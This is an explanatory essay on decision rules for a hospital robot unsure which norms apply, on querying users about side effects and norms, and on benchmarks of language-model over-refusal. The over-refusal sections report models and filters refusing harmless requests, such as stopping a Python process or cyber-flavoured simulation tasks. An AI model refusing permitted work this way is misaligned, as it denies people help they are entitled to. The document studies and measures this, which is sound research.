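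| | Lounge (L) | Ward (W) | Isolation room (E) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak aloud | 0 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Show text | 4 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Leave | 10 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Summon the team | 40 | 34 | 0 | 40 |

The robot never presses the button, but it now leaves instead of showing the text, as it did before. This violates the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies it because an action's worst payoff doesn't depend on which other actions are available.

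Minimax regret can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three actions are worth (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) in three rooms. If the robot compares them two at a time, it will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this. If a planner uses minimax regret to choose between projects from several companies, a company may be able to change the result by offering an extra project that it doesn't expect the planner to accept. A software update that adds an unused feature to a robot could change how the robot behaves everywhere.

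Defenders reply that only some added actions can affect the choice among existing ones. The economist Jörg Stoye included this idea in his axioms for minimax regret. If, in every context, some existing action is at least as good as the new one, adding the new one can't change the decision unless it is itself chosen. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people switch between two products because a shop adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps Stoye's axiom in a version of minimax regret for decisions in which evidence arrives in stages. The axiom doesn't cover the button, because pressing it would be the best action in an isolation room.

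A defender could add that the button isn't irrelevant, since it shows that the robot could do a lot of good in an isolation room. But that is a reason to press the button, not to leave. In the isolation room, Text is 2 units worse than leaving whether or not the button is there.

Another reply is to measure regret against the mean or median payoff in each context instead of the best, and Anderson and Zachary define both versions. In the hospital, both versions pick text at first. Once the robot has the button, the mean version switches to leaving, while the median version still picks text. But the median also depends on the list of actions, so adding enough actions could shift it too.

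How much this matters depends on the system. A hospital robot has a short, fixed list of actions, so its designers can check once whether an unusual action is distorting its choices. A language model can write almost anything, so it's unclear what the best available response was, and the model's regret will depend on which alternatives someone included.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

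So far, the robot has used its probabilities only to decide which rooms are plausible. Expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. With 0.90 for the lounge, 0.08 for the ward and 0.02 for the isolation room:

speak aloud: 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−20) = 7.0

show text: 0.90 × 6 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × (−2) = 5.68

leave: 0

The robot speaks, and it would also speak if it minimised average regret, because subtracting the best payoff in each room lowers every action's average by the same amount. For the same reason, the infection-control button doesn't affect the choice.

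Savage himself published axioms in 1954 under which a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility. According to Anderson and Zachary, later work showed that any rule without probabilities will sometimes break a reasonable-looking axiom. That is a good argument for using probabilities if the robot has them, but a hospital would still need a way to get them.

When there are only two contexts and two actions, expected value gives a simple test. Let p be the probability that the looser norm applies. If it does, the bolder action brings a benefit B compared with the careful one. If it doesn't, the bolder action does a harm H compared with the careful one. Being bold is worthwhile on average when

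p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the robot has ruled out the isolation room and is choosing between speech and text. Speaking gains 10 − 6 = 4 in a lounge and loses 4 − (−20) = 24 in a ward, so the robot should speak only if the probability of a lounge is above 24/28, or 0.86. Its probability for a lounge is now 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, so it speaks. If the only alternative were leaving, speaking would gain 10 in a lounge and lose 20 in a ward, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.67.

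In this two-by-two case, H is also the largest regret of the bolder action, and B is the largest regret of the cautious one. Minimax regret therefore recommends the bolder action only if B is greater than H. Expected value gives the same recommendation if both contexts have a probability of one half, so someone who uses minimax regret to avoid making up probabilities is, in this case, acting as if they had chosen 50:50.

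The formula also shows that the hospital's choice of plausibility threshold, ε, sets a numerical trade-off between harm and benefit, which the strictest-norm rule was meant to avoid. With two contexts, the rule allows the bolder action only when p is above 1 − ε. Expected value gives the same cutoff if the harm is (1 − ε)/ε times the benefit, which is 19 times for a threshold of 0.05 and 99 times for 0.01. Speaking in the ward does only six times as much harm as speaking in the lounge does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.14.

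### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses probabilities but concentrates on bad outcomes. It is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. If that fraction is 10%, speaking scores −20, because the ward and the isolation room together make up exactly the worst tenth. For text, the worst tenth consists of a 2% chance of −2 and an 8% chance of 4:

(0.02 × (−2) + 0.08 × 4) / 0.10 = 2.8

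Leaving scores 0, so the robot shows the text.

The smaller the fraction, the more cautious the robot. On these payoffs, it leaves if the fraction is below 3%, shows text between 3% and 67%, and speaks above that. CVaR equals expected value at 100% and approaches maximin as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

Rigter favours CVaR partly because it is a "coherent" risk measure, meaning it meets four conditions of rational choice. One condition is that an action must not count as riskier than another if it does at least as well in every case. A variance penalty, like the one Liampas used, can break this condition.

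Planning with CVaR can still stop an agent from acting. In one of Rigter's simulations, a gambler that planned for the worst 2% of outcomes never placed a bet. When planning for the worst 20%, an ordinary CVaR planner did bet, but stopped after winning a jackpot. Rigter's improved planner kept betting to raise its average total, because further bets could no longer push that total into the worst 20%. Both planners had the same CVaR, so the ordinary planner gained no benefit from stopping early.

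Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model against several reward models, which are programs that score its answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three existing ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. It proposes replacing them with a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores with their probabilities.

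### When the probabilities are wrong

Expected value is only as reliable as the robot's probabilities. Suppose that when its classifier gives the lounge a 90% chance, the room is a lounge only 80% of the time and a ward 18% of the time. The true averages are then 4.0 for speaking and 5.48 for text, so the robot loses about 1.5 units per visit by speaking. If the classifier is accurate, the robot loses about 1.3 units per visit by showing text. These losses are similar, so the better policy depends on whether anyone has tested the classifier.

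The average for text barely changes between these cases, from 5.68 to 5.48, whereas the average for speaking falls from 7.0 to 4.0. Text is a reasonable choice for a hospital that doesn't trust the classifier, and minimax regret picks it using the classifier only to decide which rooms are plausible. But if the list of plausible rooms includes one with a 0.1% chance where both speech and a lit screen are worth −50 and leaving is worth 0, text has a possible regret of 50, and the robot leaves. Anderson and Zachary similarly complain that, in planning generally, minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

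*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a compromise between minimax regret and expected value. The robot weights several sets of probabilities by how credible each is. It multiplies each action's average regret under each set by that set's weight, then picks the action whose largest result is smallest.

Suppose the robot gives its usual probabilities a weight of 1 and also considers a more worrying set, with 0.6 for the lounge, 0.3 for the ward and 0.1 for the isolation room. Under the usual set, the average regret is 2.32 for speaking and 3.64 for showing text. Under the worrying set, it is 9.2 for speaking and 2.6 for showing text. If both sets have a weight of 1, the robot shows text. It speaks only if the weight on the worrying set falls below about 0.4. As the robot gathers evidence that its classifier is accurate, it can lower that weight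 and become less cautious.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected value can account for severe harm by making H very large. If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as the bolder action would do good, the break-even probability is 0.999. The robot must then be able to tell a 99.8% chance from a 99.95% chance. At fifty visits a day, a one-in-a-thousand event happens about once every three weeks, so checking such estimates would take many months, and the hospital would learn from the accidents it wanted to prevent.

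Minimax regret has a different weakness. It treats a missed benefit as equal to a harm of the same size. Suppose speaking the message in a lounge is worth 40 instead of 10, while text is still worth 6. The largest regrets become 24 for speaking, 34 for text and 40 for leaving. The robot now speaks, even if the chance of a lounge is only just above the plausibility threshold. In that case, it avoids excess caution but risks waking a patient for an unlikely benefit.

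*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that comparing an AI with the best it could have done can't separate a disappointing result from a disaster. It proposes two other reference points. The first is how things would have gone if nobody had deployed the AI, and any result below that counts as detrimental. Even a robot knocking over a vase would count, so the definition uses the second reference point to measure how bad the result is. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is usually far lower. Performance becomes more catastrophic as it falls from the first value towards the second, which often means undoing benefits that people have built up.

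A hospital could use the no-robot comparison as a limit. It might first rule out any action that could leave someone more than 10 units worse off than if the robot hadn't come, then choose by expected value among the rest. This would rule out speaking as long as the ward was a plausible setting, so the robot would show the text. The hospital would again need a plausibility threshold for the limit, but only for severe harms, and the robot could still weigh minor ones.

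### Small losses over many visits

A robot that makes fifty visits a day gains about 350 units if it always speaks, 284 if it always shows text and nothing if it always leaves, as it does under the strictest-norm rule with ε at 0.01. The loss from a single refusal looks small, so a hospital that reviewed its robot's decisions one at a time might never notice the total.

Repetition also makes bold behaviour less risky. If the rooms vary independently, speaking beats text on about 88% of days. Even in the worst 10% of months, speaking has the higher total, at roughly 9,900 units against 8,400 for text. The hospital would therefore choose speaking if it applied CVaR to monthly totals, but text if it applied CVaR to each visit separately.

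Rigter calls these the static and the dynamic view of risk, and illustrates them with a process that takes one of two equally likely turns at each of two steps. The average cost over the worst half of complete runs is 3, but the cost is 4 if the planner assumes the worse turn at each step. Caution at every step compounds, so an assistant that is slightly too careful in each reply can be far too careful over a long conversation.

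The averaging argument has limits. Rigter distinguishes randomness, which evens out over many runs, from ignorance about how the world works, which doesn't. If the robot's camera mistakes one ward for a lounge, the robot will make the same mistake every evening and wake the same patients. Irreversible harms don't average out either. A monthly total also doesn't show that the people who benefit in the lounge are not the ones who lose sleep.

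### The rules side by side

On the original payoffs, half of the rules and settings in the table below choose text. That result depends heavily on having a middle option that does fairly well everywhere. If the robot could only speak or leave, the largest regrets would be 20 for speaking and 10 for leaving, so minimax regret would make it leave. CVaR over the worst 10% would also make it leave, but expected value would still make it speak. Minimax regret and CVaR therefore reduce excess caution mainly when the robot has a useful option that is only slightly risky.

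| Rule | What the scores measure | Speak aloud | Show text | Leave | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest-norm rule, ε = 0.01 | Permitted in every plausible room? | no | no | yes | leaves |
| Strictest-norm rule, ε = 0.05 | Permitted in every plausible room? | no | yes | yes | shows text |
| Strictest-norm rule, ε = 0.10 | Permitted in every plausible room? | yes | yes | yes | speaks |
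| Threshold on actions, at least 0.95 | Probability that the action is permitted | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | shows text |
| Maximin, with leaving as the baseline | Worst payoff | −20 | −2 | 0 | leaves |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lower is better) | 24 | 4 | 10 | shows text |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Average payoff in the worst tenth of cases | −20 | 2.8 | 0 | shows text |
| Expected value | Average payoff | 7.0 | 5.68 | 0 | speaks |

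## What does the AI gain by asking instead of defaulting?

All of these rules make the hospital robot act on what it already knows. If someone nearby can tell the robot which room it is in, the robot can keep a strict default and drop that default wherever the answer shows it isn't needed.

The value of an answer depends on what the robot would have done without one. With a truthful answer, it would speak in a lounge, show text in a ward and leave an isolation room, for an average of 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.32 units per visit.

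| What the robot does if it doesn't ask | Average per visit | Gain from a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks | 7.0 | 2.32 |
| Shows text | 5.68 | 3.64 |
| Leaves | 0 | 9.32 |

The most cautious systems gain the most from asking questions. For example, if interrupting a nurse carries a penalty of 3 units, a robot that would otherwise leave gains a great deal by asking, but one that would otherwise speak shouldn't ask.

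Asking must also follow the norms of the setting. A robot that asks aloud whether it may speak could wake the patient. It has to ask in a way that would be acceptable in any room it might plausibly be in, which here means going out and finding someone in the corridor.

### Which side effects to ask about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how a robot could choose which questions to ask its user. The robot sorts the features it could change into those it knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the unsure ones alone until the user says it may change them, which is prohibitive closure applied to side effects. Its default is the best plan within those limits, and answers can only add to its options. A badly chosen question therefore wastes the user's time but doesn't make the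 robot less safe, as long as the answers are true.

In one example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths go through a closed door, and some of those also require moving a box. The user might object to the robot crossing the carpet, opening the door, or moving the box.

To find out which features matter, the robot first assumes that the user allows everything and works out the best plan, which is to cross the carpet. It then rules out the carpet and plans again, this time to move a box and open the door. It keeps ruling out combinations of the features its plans have affected until no new ones appear. Only four features matter, namely the carpet, the door and two of the boxes. A third box and another door never matter, whatever the user says, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. It can also skip planning for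 11 of the 16 possible combinations of the four features, because an earlier plan covers them.

The user may not want to answer even four questions, so the robot picks a set of a fixed size, q, by minimax regret:

regret(q) = the largest value of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)], over every set q′ of the same size and every possible c

Here c is the set of changes the user would really allow, and u(q, c) is the value of the best plan open to the robot after it has asked about q. To illustrate, suppose a long way round changes nothing and takes 14 steps. Crossing the carpet takes 4, using only the door takes 9, and using the door takes 6 if the robot also moves the first box or 7 if it moves the second. The robot may ask about two features:

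| Ask about | Worst case | Steps taken | Steps after better questions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows only the door and first box | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | User allows only the door and first box | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Door and first box | User allows only the carpet | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so if the robot could ask only one question, it would ask about the carpet, even if the user would almost certainly say no to that and yes to the door. Zhang and colleagues also tried a model in which the user says yes with a given probability. Their method still beat a greedy one, except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

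The test consisted of 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets in random places. The method always found the minimax-regret questions, and it was faster than an exhaustive search. It outperformed the greedy method most when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, which ones it chose hardly mattered. The robot knew exactly what each action would change, and it learned nothing about the other carpets from an answer about one. A real user who doesn't mind one dirty carpet probably won't mind the next, so a real robot might get by with fewer questions.

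### When the robot has no safe plan yet

That method improves on a safe plan the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the harder case, where every plan that achieves the goal has a side effect the user hasn't approved. A plan must reach the goal, so standing still doesn't count as a solution. The robot asks one question at a time until it either has a safe plan or has proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user, which is much better than doing nothing without explanation.

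Suppose both routes to the switch go through the same door, then one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that it is allowed to use the door, and a 60% chance each for crossing the rug and moving the box. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes at once. The more obvious approach, which is to take the likeliest route and ask about its likeliest part, starts with the rug and takes 2.24 questions on average.

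The algorithm finds the door by giving each feature a score:

score = (chance of a yes) × (share of blocking sets it is in) + (chance of a no) × (share of routes it is in)

A blocking set is a minimal group of features that closes every route if the user forbids them all. The two blocking sets here are the door by itself, and the rug and box together. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

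This score can favor the wrong first question. If the door has a 90% chance and the rug and box have 10% each, the door still scores highest, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rug and the box would take an average of 2.09, since two refusals would prove that no safe route exists. A slower version of the algorithm gets this case right because it also estimates how likely a safe plan is to exist.

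On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both versions asked close to the fewest questions possible. With 14 carpets, calculating the ideal question took about 41 seconds each time, and both versions were far quicker. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the slower version came closest to an imaginary questioner who knew all the answers in advance. However, no person answered these questions, and the robot's estimates of how likely the user was to say yes were accurate by design.

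### Asking about the norms of a place

Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot asked about norms directly. Their framework lets it ask which actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a place, though in the test it asked only about permission. Its six actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. At each of the ten places it could ask up to three questions, picked at random, and a session took about ten seconds. The experimenter typed in answers based on earlier studies of norms.

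Pepper learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a bathroom, classroom, library or office. It never asked about six of the 30 combinations of action and place, including walking in a library, so prohibitive closure would forbid it to walk there. With a method like Zhang and colleagues', it would have asked early on about walking, since most tasks require it.

The answers Pepper got also varied between places of the same kind. It visited two places of each kind and could ask at most 30 questions in all. It learned 24 norms, so at most six of its questions were repeats, and six of its norms show conflicting answers. So every time Pepper asked the same question in a second place of the same kind, it got a different answer. For example, talking quietly was forbidden in one library and allowed in the other. Yet Pepper recorded a norm as completely certain after a single answer.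 A robot that relaxes its default because of one "yes" should probably relax it only in that place.

### Asking what the designer wants

Inverse reward design leaves a robot unsure about anything its designer's reward formula wasn't tested on. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, reduce this doubt by having the designer choose from small sets of formulas. In their example, Alice writes a formula for a flight-booking assistant that penalises price and stops. It picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The system then offers her two formulas that both ignore stops. One would book an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight one. She picks the first, and the system learns that she dislikes flying overnight. It couldn't have learned this from her original formula, which reveals only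 her favourite flight, because she wanted neither of these two.

The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers the system can't predict. The second rules out questions Alice would answer almost at random.

With simulated designers, as few as five small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the system picked the questions at random. Choosing them by information gain improved behaviour further. But no question can reveal how a designer feels about lava if the training environment has none. The system also plans with the average of the rewards it still considers possible, so it isn't cautious while it waits for answers.

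Liampas addresses both problems with batches of new environments and a cautious planner. In his simulations, the 2018 method got close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward, though he used one of its weaker ways of choosing questions to save computing time. His own method identified the reward after a single question, but the simulated designer had to answer that question separately for each of ten environments. The method stopped working when he let one answer cover a whole batch.

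His cautious planner got much less reward than an ordinary one while it was unsure what the true reward was, but the shortfall largely disappeared once answers to its questions resolved the uncertainty. That is good evidence for combining a strict default with questions, though the result comes from a small simulated grid where a program with access to the true reward answered every question immediately.

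### Wrong answers and missing authority

Zhang and colleagues' robots treat each answer as final, but it is safer to treat it as evidence. Suppose the hospital robot asks whether it is in a lounge, and the person it asks is wrong 5% of the time. After a "yes", the chance that the robot is in a ward falls from 8% to about 0.5%, and the chance that it is in an isolation room falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The robot may then speak, even with ε at 0.01. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a ward after a "yes" is still about 2%, so the robot shows text instead.

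This handles honest mistakes but not people who want the robot to misbehave. The robot also learns nothing from a visitor who would say "lounge" in any room, or from a tired nurse who says yes to everything, as a nurse asked fifty questions a day could easily start to do.

The person the robot asks may also lack the authority to decide. A visitor can tell the robot what room it is in but can't waive the ward's rules. In Scheutz and Arnold's painkiller case, the patient would gladly have said yes, but only the absent doctor could authorise the dose. When nobody with authority is available, the robot has to use its default, so it still needs a sensible one even if it can ask.

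A robot also has to notice that there is something to ask. The NormAct planners often didn't, so letting them ask questions wouldn't have helped much.

### When a question sends the wrong message

Asking can also do harm. Robots that take spoken instructions typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguous phrase, before checking whether the request is acceptable. If someone says "destroy the computer" and there are two computers, the robot asks which one. It might refuse to destroy either, but its question suggests that it is willing.

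*Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports two experiments that Jackson ran with Tom Williams. In one, 60 people read about a robot asking either which of two computers to inspect or which to destroy. In the other, 58 people watched a video of a Pepper robot asking either which computer to inspect or which to knock over. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the damage would be permissible and whether the robot would think so. In the video experiment, both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more among people who saw the robot ask which computer to knock over. They came to see the robot as more willing to do damage, and they objected less to the damage themselves.

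The robot's question may not have caused the change in ratings. The human's request also differed between the groups, and hearing someone calmly tell a robot to knock over a computer might suggest that the computer is broken. Jackson acknowledges this. A third group that heard the request without the robot's question would have helped separate the two effects. People also gave their ratings straight after one short exchange, so the ratings don't show whether the change lasts or affects what people do.

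Jackson's remedy takes little enough effort to be worth adopting. Before it replies, the robot simulates each possible meaning of the request and discards those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it says it is assuming that meaning and acts on it. If none remain, it explains why. For example, if the robot is told to fetch "the vase" when one vase is plastic and the other is too fragile to move, it fetches the plastic one. Jackson reports that this approach reduced both problems in a further experiment.

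A robot that is unsure of its setting can't always rule out forbidden meanings, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It could instead ask about the norm before the details, with a question like "Is it all right to speak in here?" Starting with "Which patient should I speak to?" would suggest that the robot is willing to break the rule.

### How people take a refusal

If the answer is no, or never comes, the robot has to refuse. In 2025, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested which reasons people want to hear. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three such requests and chose between four refusals each time:

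| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| None | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

The pattern was nearly the same however wrong or difficult the request was. One participant who preferred the moral reason alone objected that the robot's throwing ability shouldn't decide the matter. Hanson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips in which robots facing moral dilemmas kept more trust and drew less blame when they justified their choices by norms than when they only explained what caused those choices.

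These results apply less well to refusals under a strict default. Participants rated even the mildest requests 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness, whereas a robot following the strictest plausible norms will often refuse requests that are fine. If a robot in a lounge refused to speak by saying "that would be wrong", the explanation would be false and rather irritating. The accurate reason is that the robot doesn't know whether it may speak there, and the experiment didn't include refusals that gave this reason. Such a refusal has the clear advantage of prompting the listener to supply the missing fact. It should probably also be mild, since Jackson found that a refusal's politeness should match the severity of the request.

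### What to do while waiting

The robot still needs a default between asking and hearing back. A strict one makes sense if a mistake would be hard to undo and the task can wait. Suppose the message loses one unit of value per minute, and the robot waits in the corridor for a truthful answer. If asking has no other downside, it is better than speaking at once as long as the answer comes within about two minutes and twenty seconds. It is better than leaving for good as long as the answer comes within ten minutes, after which the message has no value.

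While the robot waits for an answer, it can do any part of the job that would be allowed whatever the answer is, such as going as far as the edge of the carpet. It can also ask for a more limited permission. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether it may open a door if it closes it afterwards, and a user who has refused to have the door left open may well agree to that.

A strict default is dangerous when delay causes harm. If the beeping in a room might be a patient alarm, the robot should immediately message the nurses' station to say what it hears and ask whether it is an alarm, rather than wait quietly in the corridor to be told which norms apply. The message wouldn't disturb anyone in the room, and it would alert the nurses if the alarm is real.

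## What does over-refusal in language models show about the cost of caution?

The hospital robot is an invented case, and most tests of cautious robots have been small simulations. Language models provide much more evidence. They constantly answer requests, usually without knowing who is asking or why, and they can always refuse. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

In a well-known example, a programmer asked Meta's Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process" (reprinted in Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*).

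### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse, partly by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model has to learn from these examples what makes a request dangerous. If nearly every training request containing "kill" ends in a refusal, refusing whenever that word appears fits the examples about as well as judging what the person wants. A simulated mouse made a similar mistake when it learned to run to the corner instead of the cheese.

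*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that early tests identified this overfitting to words as a primary cause of over-refusal. The choice of training examples seems to matter more than model size. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on one benchmark, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size from a different developer, refused 0.80%. Models from the same family tended to behave alike across sizes and generations.

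Some refusals come from separate filters, called classifiers, rather than from the model. Developers use them to scan requests, and they can block a request before the model answers. The user sees a refusal either way, but retraining the model won't fix a filter's mistakes.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

The basic measures are two rates:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

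harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered unsafely / all harmful requests

A test needs to report both how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones, because a model can bring the first rate to zero by answering everything and the second by refusing everything. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones.

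Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Cui and colleagues followed with OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 machine-written prompts that seem toxic but are meant to be harmless. Its hard subset contains about 1,300 prompts that several leading models of the time refused.

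Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Searching for stock phrases like "I can't help with that" is easy but unreliable. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) compared that method with the judgments of two other language models. Phrase-matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase-matching gave a lower rate than the judges, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational way.

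Judges agree much better about refusals than about harm. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the over-refusal rates from two judge models had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. The cost of caution is therefore easier to measure than its benefit. (The audit's XSTest percentages also look like shares of all 450 prompts, not of the 250 safe ones, in which case the true over-refusal rates on that benchmark are nearly twice as high as published.)

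### Where current models stand

Jordan ran six commercial models on the main benchmarks in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only if both judges agreed that it was one. HarmBench, in the last column, is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench hard subset, harmless | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 94.3% |
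| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, which have evidently learned to answer harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The hard subset of OR-Bench still separates them, and so does FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts on which they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. These rates don't estimate how often ordinary users get refusals, because the prompts in these benchmarks were chosen to be likely to trigger them.

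Developers' own tests give much lower figures. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a refusal rate of 0.23% on benign requests for Opus 4.5, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a rate of 0.04% for Opus 4.6 on harmless requests with rich context. Most of the difference between 0.04% and 32.8% is probably due to the prompts.

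The over-refusal rate also depends on whether the count includes filters. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That fits Jordan's figure of 6.2% for the answers the model wrote itself, the lowest of the six. But the filter blocked another 17.4% of the same harmless prompts, so users would have been refused almost four times as often as by the model alone.

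Filters can also make a model nearly useless for some work. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items, Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, and the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. Over 99% of these refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Some of the items may have deserved a refusal, but most probably didn't, since no other developer's model refused any.

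### Does refusing more make a model safer?

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas is the largest of these studies, covering 21 open-weight models (ones anybody can download), four benchmarks and over seven million responses. It found essentially no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across the models (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and still answered 11.70% of harmful ones unsafely, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%.

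Cui and colleagues tested 32 models for OR-Bench and found that safer models tended to over-refuse more. In Jordan's table, too, the models that refused more of the hard harmless prompts also refused more of the harmful ones, in almost exactly the same order. These results suggest that this kind of caution has some benefit, although the preceding evidence seems to show that it has none.

The results are compatible if models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how suspicious they must be before they refuse. A model with poor judgment can refuse harmless requests and still answer harmful ones, and the audit included many small models of very uneven quality. Jordan's six models are more alike in judgment. If Opus 5's filter counts as part of the model, the gap between the last two columns of the table is between 61 and 75 percentage points for every model,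 while the over-refusal rate ranges from 7% to 33%. Among models like these, more caution does increase safety, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Anthropic seems to have accepted more over-refusal in exchange for this safety gain.

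Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured judgment separately from caution. They wrote 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The requests in each set describe the same task but name different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. A model's score is its refusal rate on the third kind of target minus its rate on the first, so a model scores 0 whether it refuses every request or none.

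Overall refusal rates across 19 models ran from under 1% to about 95%, but the models that refused most were not the best at telling dangerous targets from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score for this, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous targets, so any extra caution did not help it on this test.

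The score is flawed because it counts refusing the third kind of request as correct, even though those requests still describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests with openly harmful aims, which any model should refuse. Eight models, including Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models, refused these at least 95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts.

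### Does a model refuse because it fears the worst reading?

Over-refusal looks a lot like following the strictest plausible norms. The model has no way to distinguish a novelist's question about poisons from a worried parent's or a poisoner's, so it gives only a response that would be acceptable for all three. If this explains over-refusal, evidence that rules out a harmful purpose should reduce refusals, and rewording a question without changing its possible purposes should make no difference.

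*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the first prediction. It tested 12 models that take audio as input, using text-to-speech audio that sounds harmful by itself but innocent when mixed with background sound, such as the noise of a game, a kitchen or an emergency response. The core of the benchmark is 50 backgrounds with ten spoken requests each. When human listeners checked a tenth of the samples, 92% of the requests seemed harmful alone and 95.3% seemed benign with the background.

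Every model over-refused, at rates from 17.8% of requests for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background, the average rate fell for all 12 models. Asking three of the models to think through the whole scene before answering also reduced over-refusal, from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio.

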